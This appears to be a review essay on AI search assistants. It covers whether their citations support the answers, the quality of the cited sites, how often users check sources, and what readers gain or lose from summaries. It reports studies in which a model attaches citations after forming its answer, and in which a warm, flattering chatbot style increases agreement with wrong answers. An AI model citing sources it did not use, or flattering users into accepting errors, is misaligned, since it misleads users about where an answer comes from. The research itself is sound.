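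Asking the same question again can also change which sources are cited. Martinez describes a 45-day study of four AI search engines that compared the sources cited in repeated answers. Of the sources cited in either of two answers, only about 34 to 42% appeared in both. An audit of one answer may therefore be a poor guide to the links the next user will see.

### The quality of the cited sites

A page can support a statement and still be a poor source. Three studies compared the sites cited in AI Overviews with those in ordinary Google results and reached conflicting conclusions.

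Xu and colleagues found the cited sites more credible than the full set of links on the first page of results. On a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of news sites, the cited sites averaged 0.73 and the first-page links averaged 0.61. Part of the difference comes from social media and similar sites, which made up half of the first-page links but only 14% of the citations.

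In contrast, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that AI Overviews cited more low-credibility sites than ordinary search did. They collected results from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. Their ratings covered only about a fifth of the sites, and they merged the "medium" and "low" tiers into one "low" category, which may exaggerate how bad the sources were. The choice of database can't explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues still found an advantage for AI Overviews when they repeated their comparison with factuality ratings from the same database, Media Bias/Fact Check. The studies also differed in their dates, countries and questions.

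Agnoli and colleagues scored individual health pages on six criteria, such as whether the page named a qualified author and disclosed conflicts of interest. The top five ordinary search results scored slightly better than the pages cited by AI Overviews on four of the six. AI Overviews cited WebMD and Healthline relatively more often, and the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service less often. The criteria measure how much a page discloses about its origins, not whether its information is correct.

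The Xu and Agnoli studies disagree much less when an AI Overview's sources are compared only with the results people are likely to read. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites scored higher than the ordinary results, but against the top three links they score slightly lower, at 0.74 compared with 0.75. Against the top five, the two are almost equal. An AI Overview's sources are better than a full page of results that includes Facebook and Reddit, but probably no better than the top few links.

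### AI-written pages and disguised publishers

Some of the cited pages are written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, and it classed about 16% of them as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

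The 16% is more likely to be too low than too high. In the researchers' tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts as AI writing, but it failed to flag 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. The researchers could not extract text from about a quarter of the cited pages, so the share of AI writing among those is unknown.

Citing an AI-written page makes it harder to trace a claim to its origin, even if the claim is correct. A user who follows the link may find no person who observed, measured or checked it. Citation precision does not measure this problem, because the page does contain the statement. A second link may not help either, since two AI-written pages can repeat the same unnamed source and look like independent confirmation.

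Human publishers can also obscure where information comes from. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. NewsGuard found that 48.2% of 168 election answers from seven chatbots cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. A citation can correctly name the publisher without telling voters that it is partisan, which is what they most need to know about it.

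### Support does not predict accuracy

To test whether answers with well-supported statements are more accurate, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews against the physicians' criteria. On average, the overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. These scores had almost no relationship with the share of supported statements, with a correlation of 0.01 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match). For accuracy and completeness combined, overviews without citations scored 40% and those with citations scored 39%.

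The quality of the sources made little difference either. As source quality increased, accuracy and completeness rose very slightly under one set of quality criteria and fell very slightly under the other. Xu and colleagues similarly found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether they supported the claims.

Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible explanations. The cited pages may be out of date or may differ from medical consensus. Gemini may rely more on its training than on the pages, or it may write an answer first and then look for pages that agree with it. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

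How the study measured accuracy may also explain much of the result. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost, but a verifier checks only what is present. For example, an overview could make three well-supported statements about a head injury and omit every warning sign that requires an ambulance. It would score well on support but badly on the physicians' criteria. Errors in the automatic grading would further weaken any correlation. The finding is therefore poor evidence that consulting sources is useless.

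It is better evidence against treating citations as a sign of quality. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. Users cannot identify these answers by checking whether they have links or cite a well-known publisher. Developers also cannot assume that choosing better sources will make answers more faithful or more correct.

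### Citations attached after the answer

The possibility that a model writes first and finds a source later is hard to test, because the finished answer can look identical either way. When Wallat and colleagues studied this post-rationalisation, they looked for it by tampering with the sources. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with better controls. It works as follows:

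1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence. The passage it did cite stays in place.
3. The model answers the same question again, and the researchers check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

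In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, which had nothing to do with the film.

The citation moved for 14%, 15% and 9% of sentences on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven.

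The test needs a control because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. In the main version, removing the four added words restores the original prompt and the model repeats its original answer, so the control rate is zero. In another version, the researchers added words to a passage that the answer had already cited for a different sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79 to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the added words, so the high rate is not evidence of post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues did not use this control, and they tested a much larger model. Their figure of up to 57% is therefore not directly comparable with the newer ones.

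The test has limits even with the control. The altered passage still contains words that hint at the answer, so a model has some reason to cite it. A citation that stays in place may also have been added after the model reached its answer. The test shows how easily matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not how the model reached its answer. It also provides little evidence of how often the large commercial assistants do this.

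Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None of them post-rationalised clearly less often than the original. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points or more, so a large improvement is unlikely.

Post-rationalisation matters little to a user who only wants to confirm a statement, as long as the cited page supports it. It does harm when someone relies on the answer being based on that page. If the leaflet's publisher corrected the dose, an assistant that had used the leaflet would change its answer, but one repeating its training data could give the old dose and cite the new leaflet.

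## Do people check the sources, and what do they believe if they do not?

A reader has to look at the cited page to find out that it does not support an answer. If few people look, a bad citation may be as persuasive as a good one. Skipping the check would matter less if people at least checked the answers most likely to be wrong or harmful.

### How often people open a cited page

The best record of ordinary behaviour comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew used an app to record the web pages that 900 US adults visited in March 2025. In April, it repeated their 68,879 different Google searches to see which ones produced an AI summary, and about 18% did.

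| What the user did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% may be slightly too low, because Pew counted only the first three links in each summary and could miss a click on the fourth. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking, since some people open a source to read more, and others check an answer by opening an ordinary result or searching again. The data also predate Google's 2026 changes to the links in its AI answers.

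The table does not show that summaries cause people to click less. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions. Many of these need only a short answer, so some users would not have clicked a link even without a summary.

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew (2026) modelled 91,121 visits to results pages. They adjusted for query length, whether the query began with a question word, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. After these adjustments, the odds of clicking a result on short keyword searches were still about half as high when an AI Overview was present. The gap was smaller for longer queries. Users were also still more likely to end their session after seeing an AI Overview, but this difference was much smaller for searches that began with a question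 word.

The model adjusts for the wording of a search but not for what the person wanted to know, and the researchers say they cannot make causal claims. A randomised experiment that hid AI Overviews from some users gives better evidence of cause.

Individual habits affected clicking more than AI Overviews did. In the same model, a person whose tendency to click was one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking a result.

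Ouyang and Narechania gave people more reason to check by asking 12 undergraduates to use nine assistants and judge the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning the references. The students still left most references unopened. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for assistants with less accurate references, such as Qwen. Twelve students are too few to rank the assistants, and some may already have known the answers to questions such as why leaves change colour.

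### What citations do to trust

A link can affect what people believe even if they never open it. Li and Aral (2025) tested this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with 4,927 US adults and nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. One group read text from real AI Overviews with references, and another read the same text without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

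References raised the trust score by 0.091 points (standard error 0.020), a small effect equal to about 1.5% of the scale's range. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. References also raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points.

The researchers also tested bad references. For seven of the questions, they made a second version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each participant in the references group saw three of these altered answers. Trust was 0.021 points lower when an answer had a bad link, but the difference was not statistically significant.

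Li and Aral conclude that even invalid references increase trust, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They changed only one reference in each answer, so any others could still have reassured readers. The changed reference led to an irrelevant page in only two of the seven questions, and was a broken link in the rest. The estimate for those two questions is so uncertain (a fall of 0.009 points, with a standard error of 0.066) that an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of references without the experiment detecting it.

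In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each participant received answers with no citations, one citation or five. Some participants got citations from a web search for the answer, while others got random ones from other people's questions. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, although people who rate assistants' answers tend to prefer more citations.

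The paper's figures only weakly support its claim that trust rose even when the citations were random. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower, which leaves a gain of about 0.13 for random citations. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so that gain could be due to chance.

Much of the gap between random and relevant citations probably reflects chance differences between the groups. Citations appeared as bare numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations, so for the other 90% they could not have known whether the citations were relevant. The analysis also treats ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

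Both experiments therefore suggest that citations raise trust slightly before anyone reads them. Neither shows how much of that gain remains when all the citations are irrelevant. Both also used answers from early 2024, when people were less used to seeing citations in AI answers.

### What happens when people do check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. People who already doubt an answer have more reason to check it, so this does not show that checking reduced their trust. Participants' ratings did not change significantly after they checked a citation, even when the citation was random.

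Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded in more detail how people check answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions designed to trip up chatbots, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong for three of the six. Participants could message the chatbot, press a button to search Google or use any other site. A browser extension logged the pages they opened.

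Participants had almost the same odds of opening an ordinary website to check the chatbot's answer whether the answer was right or wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was about 0.6 to 1.7, so there could still be a moderate difference.

Checking depended much more on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none, so nearly three quarters either always or never checked this way. Yet when the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to trust, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. People may believe they judge each answer on its merits when they are mostly following a habit.

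Only 1% of the ordinary web pages that participants opened came from links in the chatbot's answers. Most people who checked an answer did their own search instead. Pew's 1% figure may therefore exclude a lot of checking. However, the participants in this study had all agreed to install a tracking extension and had a search button on every page, so they probably checked more than most people do.

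#### Asking the same chatbot

Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open websites or consult other AI tools, but more likely to message the chatbot that had given the answer. Yazan and colleagues interpret this as using the chatbot to check its own answer. This is a weak check, because the chatbot may repeat its mistake or rely on the same misleading page.

The link between trust and checking is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper treats trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment, but the researchers measured it after the six questions. Someone who had checked the answers and found three errors might well report less trust as a result.

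#### Warm and neutral chatbots

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" When the answer was wrong, people who used the warm chatbot had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. Warmth did not significantly affect whether participants checked.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers (p = 0.030), but the estimate for correct answers was nearly as large and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). A warm style may simply make people agree more often, whether the chatbot is right or wrong. The effect was not significant when the researchers combined all the answers.

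#### Whether checking helps

Opening more websites did not predict more correct answers. This may be because the researchers chose questions on which websites disagree, and because they counted the pages participants opened without recording what they read there.

People who consulted other AI tools more often scored higher, and the paper suggests consulting them as a way to check. But participants did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the higher scores may reflect the kind of person who consults several tools.

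*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) describes a more encouraging experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which providing sources made people more confident in their own responses. Checking the sources also helped people recognise when they could rely on the AI's answer, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Sources can therefore help people who read them, but they may also make people more confident without making them better informed.

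### When not checking is reasonable

A person who rarely checks may be making a sensible choice. Checking is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. Suppose that one answer in 20 is wrong and that a check takes two minutes and always finds the error. Someone who checks everything then spends 40 minutes for each error found. That is too long to spend finding a wrong release date for a film, but it may be well worth it to find a wrong dose of a medicine.

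Aral and colleagues describe two experiments in which AI search tools halved the time people spent on tasks. People were about as accurate as they were with ordinary search when the AI was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Laboratory studies can make trust look less reasonable than it is. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot wrong half the time, without telling participants. People with high trust did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The same trust would probably have helped them if the chatbot had been right nine times out of ten.

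Over-reliance means accepting an answer when it is wrong, so a low rate of checking is not evidence of it. If people's trust is justified, we should expect them to check more often when an answer is wrong or when a mistake would be serious.

#### Do people check wrong answers more?

The logs that Yazan and colleagues collected show no sign of this. People may not notice that anything is wrong. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. One gave a starting dose of labetalol five times too high, and another advised watering a snake plant every day, which can kill it.

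Participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong answers 3.63. They could not look anything up, so the ratings do not show what they would have done if they had been given a source. But people who see little difference in accuracy between right and wrong answers have no obvious reason to check the wrong ones.

#### Do people check more when the stakes are high?

People say they check. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI at least monthly. Only 39 respondents said they never verify answers, and only 14 said they always do. About 39% said an important or high-stakes subject leads them to double-check. In the screenshot experiment, participants trusted the medical answers slightly less than the others.

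None of these studies observed whether people check more when more is at stake. Ding and colleagues found no difference in checking between political, factual and complex questions, but these categories are a poor guide to how serious an error would be. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the stakes were low because each question was worth ten pence. The survey answers are also uncertain evidence, because many of Yazan's participants said they checked selectively but actually checked always or never.

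The case that people over-rely on AI answers is therefore stronger for answers that contain errors than for answers to high-stakes questions. AI Overviews lack citations more often when a health question is high-risk, so even people who want to check a high-stakes answer may have no source to open.

### Designs that might increase checking

Many proposed designs give users a sign of how reliable an answer is. In their screenshot experiment, Warren and colleagues tested five of these "factuality indicators":

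- a label reading "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a separate speech bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing that the answer had sources
- source icons with a phrase such as "Plant experts agree".

A sixth version had no indicator. The differences between versions were small, at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and none of the indicators raised trust significantly above the version without one. The differences disappeared once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, but by then participants no longer needed the indicator.

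The experiment measured only opinions, and the screenshots had no working links, so it cannot show whether an indicator would lead anyone to open a source. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the researchers collected the data in June 2025.

Interviews with eight AI users suggest that a confidence label could reduce checking. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked its answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Others thought a percentage showed the chance that the answer was right, or how much of it came from the source. For a user who takes the first view, a wrong answer labelled high-confidence is more dangerous than one with no label.

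Making people more doubtful does not necessarily make them check. Li and Aral highlighted uncertain passages in orange and, in some answers, well-supported ones in green. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points, more than references had raised it. But people spent about five seconds less on each question than those who saw the same answer without highlighting. Neither group had links to open, so readers who saw the warning had no easy way to act on it. Warren and colleagues cite another study in which highlighting uncertain text reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

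In Li and Aral's experiment, people who saw references spent about six seconds more on each question and clicked slightly more often, but this difference faded after the first few questions. Participants were no better at noticing a bad link in the first answer they saw than in later ones, even though they spent the most time on the first.

More citations may also prompt more checking. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 58% of people who saw five citations per answer checked at least one during the session, compared with 25% of those who saw one. But people are more likely to hover over a citation by accident when there are five, and the extra checking does not show that anyone read the cited page.

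Making sources easier to check looks more promising than adding warnings. Aral and colleagues propose that every significant claim in an AI answer should link to the passage that supports it. They expect such links to encourage deeper reading but do not test whether they do. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the supporting material appears inside the answer, for example in a drop-down panel, than when they have to follow a link. Some of their interviewees also wanted to see the exact words the AI had taken from a source.

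An excerpt could help people who never open links. If the leaflet's full sentence appeared below "Two a day is fine", a user could see the seven-day limit without leaving the answer. But the assistant would still choose the excerpt, and could leave out the limit there too.

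## What do readers gain and lose when they get a summary instead of the original?

A user who never opens the source may still be better off with a paraphrase, because a link to a text they cannot read gives them nothing. What they lose depends on what they wanted. Someone looking up a medicine may want any of four things:

- a fact, such as the maximum dose
- an understanding of the subject, such as how the medicine works and whom it suits
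- a way to judge the source, such as its author, date and publisher
- information they did not know to ask for, such as a warning about alcohol.

Researchers have tested the first two much more than the last two.

### When the original is unusable

Many documents are too hard for the people who need them. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over half of US adults read below the level of sixth grade, which children start at about 11. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) cites British figures that put the average reading age at about nine.

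Radiology reports, in which a specialist describes a patient's scan, are a clear example. Alabed and colleagues reviewed 38 studies in which language models rewrote these reports for patients. On a standard readability formula, the original CT reports required university-level reading skills, while the rewritten ones suited a reader aged about 12 or 13. US law gives patients immediate access to their reports, and British patients can read theirs in an app. But radiologists write for other doctors, and most departments have no time to produce a second version for patients. So without an AI paraphrase, many patients would have only the original.

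An assistant can also translate a document, or read out the key line of a form that a blind person's software cannot process. There is little evidence on these uses. Most of the radiology studies produced reports in English, and two trials of simplified text that Guidroz and colleagues cite included only 23 readers with dyslexia and 18 with intellectual disabilities.

The people who gain most from a paraphrase are often the least able to check it. If the original is behind a paywall or in a language the user does not know, a paraphrase may be the only version they can read, and they cannot compare it with the source.

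### Do readers understand rewritten texts better?

Guidroz and colleagues at Google ran the largest trial, which tested the company's Gemini model. They randomly assigned 4,563 US adults to original or simplified versions of 31 short texts, including medical papers, leases and news about robotics. Gemini wrote the simplified versions, which were meant to keep all the information in the originals. Nobody read texts on a subject they had studied. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each.

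People who read the simplified versions got 48.2% of the questions right, compared with 44.3% for people who read the originals (95% confidence interval for the gain 1.6 to 6.3 percentage points). Guessing would have given a score of 20%. The gain was about as large when people could not look back at the text.

Most of the improvement came from medical papers, where scores rose by 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for technology and 3.5 for law. Scores on the other two subjects, biology and literature, probably fell slightly, because the average gain was only 3.9. The smaller gains are called significant in the paper's discussion, but the medical estimate has a margin of error of about six points either way. If the other estimates are similarly uncertain, those gains could be due to chance.

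Simplified texts also raised readers' confidence by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The increase was significant even for biology and literature, where understanding apparently did not improve.

The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular interest in the texts, which probably lowered everyone's scores. A patient reading about their own disease would try harder, but it is unknown whether simplification would then help more or less.

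#### Plain-language summaries of research

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments. Fifty people without medical training each read three summaries written by experts. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot at least three questions and then read an AI summary tailored to those questions. They did better on comprehension questions about the tailored summaries than about the expert ones.

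The tailored summaries may not account for all of the gain. Participants discussed the research with a chatbot before reading them, and they always read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped. Only 50 of the 83 people who began the study finished it. Chan and colleagues also found that personalising summaries can introduce false claims and reinforce what the reader already believes.

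AI summaries are not always easier to understand than human ones. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) compared 18 AI summaries with 18 human ones. Chan and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that AI can match or exceed people on readability and informativeness. However, they also cite work by Guo and colleagues in which readers rated AI and human summaries similarly but understood the human ones better.

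#### Radiology reports

That gap between ratings and understanding weakens the evidence on radiology reports. In the studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, patients and other laypeople rated their own understanding at an average of 2.16 out of 5 for the original reports and 4.04 for the rewritten ones. These ratings do not show whether people understood the reports correctly.

Some of the samples were also tiny. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* found that patients were confident they understood 26% of the original reports and 98% of the summaries. These percentages are based on 118 responses, which appear to come from four patients.

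*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* mentions early evidence that simplified reports also do better in tests of actual understanding, but warns that a simpler version may lose nuance or fail to convey the doctor's uncertainty.

### Does simplifying always cost accuracy?

Checkers found no errors in most rewritten radiology reports, but Alabed and colleagues estimate that 7.2% had an inaccurate, missing or invented detail (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 10.0%). An estimated 0.9% had clinically significant errors, which could change the apparent diagnosis or its severity, though this figure comes from only two studies. Simplified reports may therefore seriously mislead about one patient in a hundred.

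Summaries do less well on other measures. In the study of ChatGPT's summaries, radiologists judged that 83% represented the original findings "extremely" or "very well". In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists found that the output of a model asked to write for fifth-graders was accurate 85% of the time. These models are now old, and accuracy seems to improve with each generation. Clinicians rated the accuracy of GPT-4's reports at 4.77 out of 5, compared with 4.09 for GPT-3.5.

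A comprehension question can also miss an error. In the trial by Guidroz and colleagues, the question with the largest gain was about what a lung disease does to the lungs. Readers of the simplified text were 38 points more likely to know the answer. But the original called the disease "increasingly recognized", which may only mean that doctors diagnose it more often, while the simplified text described it as "becoming more common". The question did not test this change, so it could measure only the benefit of simplifying. The researchers used an AI model to check for lost or distorted claims when they developed the system, but they do not report how many errors the trial's texts contained.

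#### Simplifying and shortening

A simplified text can keep every claim in the original, but a summary has to leave some out. Many of the rewritten radiology reports were longer than the originals because the models added definitions and explanations. Trials of simplification are therefore weak evidence that short summaries are safe.

Readers who could have understood the original have more to lose from a summary. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study by Etkin and colleagues in which people with strong reading skills understood AI summaries less accurately than the original texts, possibly because the summaries omitted important details. In their summaries, models also tend to state scientific claims more broadly than the original does.

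Accuracy matters because it affects what the reader believes. A patient who would misread an exact report may get a truer picture of their health from a simpler, slightly less exact one. The same rewriting could mislead a doctor who would have understood the original. It is hard to know how often simplifying is worthwhile, because Guidroz and colleagues measured understanding without counting errors, while most of the radiology studies asked clinicians to rate accuracy but did not test what patients understood. Showing readers both versions would avoid the choice, and in several studies that Alabed and colleagues cite, patients wanted to see the original and simplified reports side by side.

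### Are people faster and more accurate with an assistant?

People who only want a fact, or a few facts to support a decision, usually find them faster with an assistant. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the United States to pick the better delivery vehicle from pairs of cars, judged by cargo space relative to length. One group used a search engine and the other used an AI tool based on GPT-3.5, which gave a written answer.

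Each person made five choices. The researchers picked the last one because the model tended to get it wrong, giving a Toyota's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down.

| | AI tool | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 1.6 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Correct on the four easy choices | 95% | 92% |
| Correct on the hard choice | 47% | 93% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

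The difference on the easy choices was not significant. On the hard one, 27 of the 51 people with the AI tool received a wrong answer, and all 27 followed it without trying another query. The two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

The researchers picked a question the model would fail, so the 47% is not an estimate of how often assistants mislead people. They also ran the experiment in 2023 with a model that could not search the web. The more lasting result is that people accepted a wrong answer as readily as a right one.

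In a second experiment, with 120 people, the model's least certain numbers appeared in red for some participants. This raised accuracy on the hard choice from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when reliable numbers also appeared in green. The warnings worked mainly because they prompted people to ask again, which readers in Li and Aral's highlighting experiment could not do.

Other comparisons point the same way. Yazan and colleagues summarise several of them:

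- Liang and colleagues gave people 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search. Performance did not differ, but people worked less and were more satisfied with the chatbot.
- Kaiser and colleagues asked people to choose the best of several options with ChatGPT or Google. ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and chose about as well.
- Si and colleagues found that people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than by reading Wikipedia passages, with similar accuracy overall. They did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong.
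- In a study by Kim and colleagues, people with access to AI gave less accurate answers to medical questions than people without it, even though they were free to consult other sources.

The preference for assistants may not apply to every AI answer, since an experiment that hid Google's AI Overviews left satisfaction unchanged.

Using both an LLM and a search engine takes longer but may give more accurate results. In *Rethinking Search: A Study of University Students' Perspectives on Using LLMs and Traditional Search Engines* (2025), students who used only GPT took about 19 minutes to finish their tasks, those who used only Google took 24, and those who used both took 30 and were the most accurate.

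### Do people learn less about the subject?

A person who wants to understand a subject may lose something by skipping the work of finding and comparing sources. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, tested this idea in seven experiments with 10,462 people. In most, participants researched a topic using either an AI summary or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

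*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three main experiments, in which people who used summaries spent less time learning, reported learning fewer new things and wrote shorter advice that varied less from person to person. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden from ChatGPT or Google. In the second, 1,979 people got the same information, either as linked websites or as a summary. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview.

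According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators rated advice based on AI summaries as less helpful, informative and trustworthy than advice based on web searches, without knowing how the writers had done their research.

Adding links to the summary did not remove the difference. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in that experiment clicked any link. This weakens the idea that a cited paraphrase offers the benefits of both a summary and the original.

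The experiments measured depth of knowledge indirectly, through the advice participants wrote and their own reports. Shorter advice might mean that the writer knew less or just put less effort into writing it. Participants also received the same payment however good their advice was. The blind ratings are better evidence, but they too measure the quality of the advice rather than the writer's knowledge.

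#### What knowledge tests show

Differences on knowledge tests are smaller and less consistent. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), a small experiment, people who learned with ChatGPT scored 11.62 on average and those who used Google scored 12.86, but the difference was not significant. The Google group did significantly better on two questions that required people to apply or evaluate what they had learned, but the study tested many questions separately, so some differences could be due to chance.

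*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) found almost no difference between ChatGPT users and Google users on two of its tasks. The average scores were 67.9 for ChatGPT users and 66.6 for Google users on one task, and 41.2 and 41.5 on the other.

AI assistants may affect readers' reasoning more than their recall. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) describes an experiment by Stadler and colleagues in which 91 German students had 20 minutes to research sunscreens and advise someone on using them. Students who used ChatGPT reported less mental effort but gave weaker arguments than those who used Google.

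But more effort does not always improve understanding. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) compared ways of writing notes beside a document, from fully manual to mostly automatic. Readers who did more of the work themselves did not understand the document better. All the readers had the original in front of them, so the result does not show that a summary can replace it.

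*The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that link the use of language models in education with higher achievement. The meta-analyses cover many ways of using AI, and questioning a tutor-like assistant for an hour is very different from reading one summary.

A summary can give readers the main points of a subject. It seems less likely to prepare them to argue about the subject or give advice on it, though the evidence comes mostly from people with little reason to care about the topic.

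### Judging a source and finding the unexpected

Search results help users judge reliability. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that the results show each page's publisher and let users see where sources disagree. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* argues that comparing pages also gives users opportunities to tell good sources from bad ones, and that a ready-made answer may reduce those opportunities.

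An assistant can report a source's author, date and funding, and it can warn the user that two sources disagree. But a paraphrase leaves out many other clues to a source's reliability. For example, a user who reads a neutral paraphrase of a page recommending certain pills won't see that the page is crowded with adverts for them. The user then has to trust the assistant's judgement of the source as well as its account of the content.

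Attribution is also easy to lose in rewriting. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) put a news article through 100 rounds of AI rewriting. People who read the result answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for the original. The rewriting preserved the story's two main figures fairly well but tended to drop supporting details and attribution. Ordinary answers don't go through 100 rounds, but a reader would need the missing details to judge where the story came from.

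A summary works least well for information the user did not know to ask for. A user who opens a medicine leaflet to find the dose may notice the alcohol warning below it. An assistant asked only about the dose has no obvious reason to mention alcohol, although a good assistant might. The assistant's defaults also determine what users come across. In *Learning by Chatting?*, ChatGPT users did worse on two questions, one of which was to compare animal and plant protein. They noted in their diaries that ChatGPT had suggested meat-based sources by default.

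The advice that Melumad and Yun collected suggests a similar narrowing, since people who used web links wrote more varied advice. But assistants can also lead people to new subjects by making it easier to ask another question. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a study of web browsing, reports evidence consistent with individual users of language models exploring more topics. These users may still miss an unexpected warning in a document if the assistant doesn't recognise that it matters to them.

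## What do developers tell assistants to do with sources?

A developer's instructions partly determine whether an assistant mentions the alcohol warning, quotes the leaflet or only links to it. Some of these instructions are in the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation and that users do not normally see.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes some of its system prompts, but not the instructions that matter most for this subject. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes one version for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it does not publish. Readers therefore can't see how Anthropic tells Claude to summarise, quote and cite the web pages it finds.

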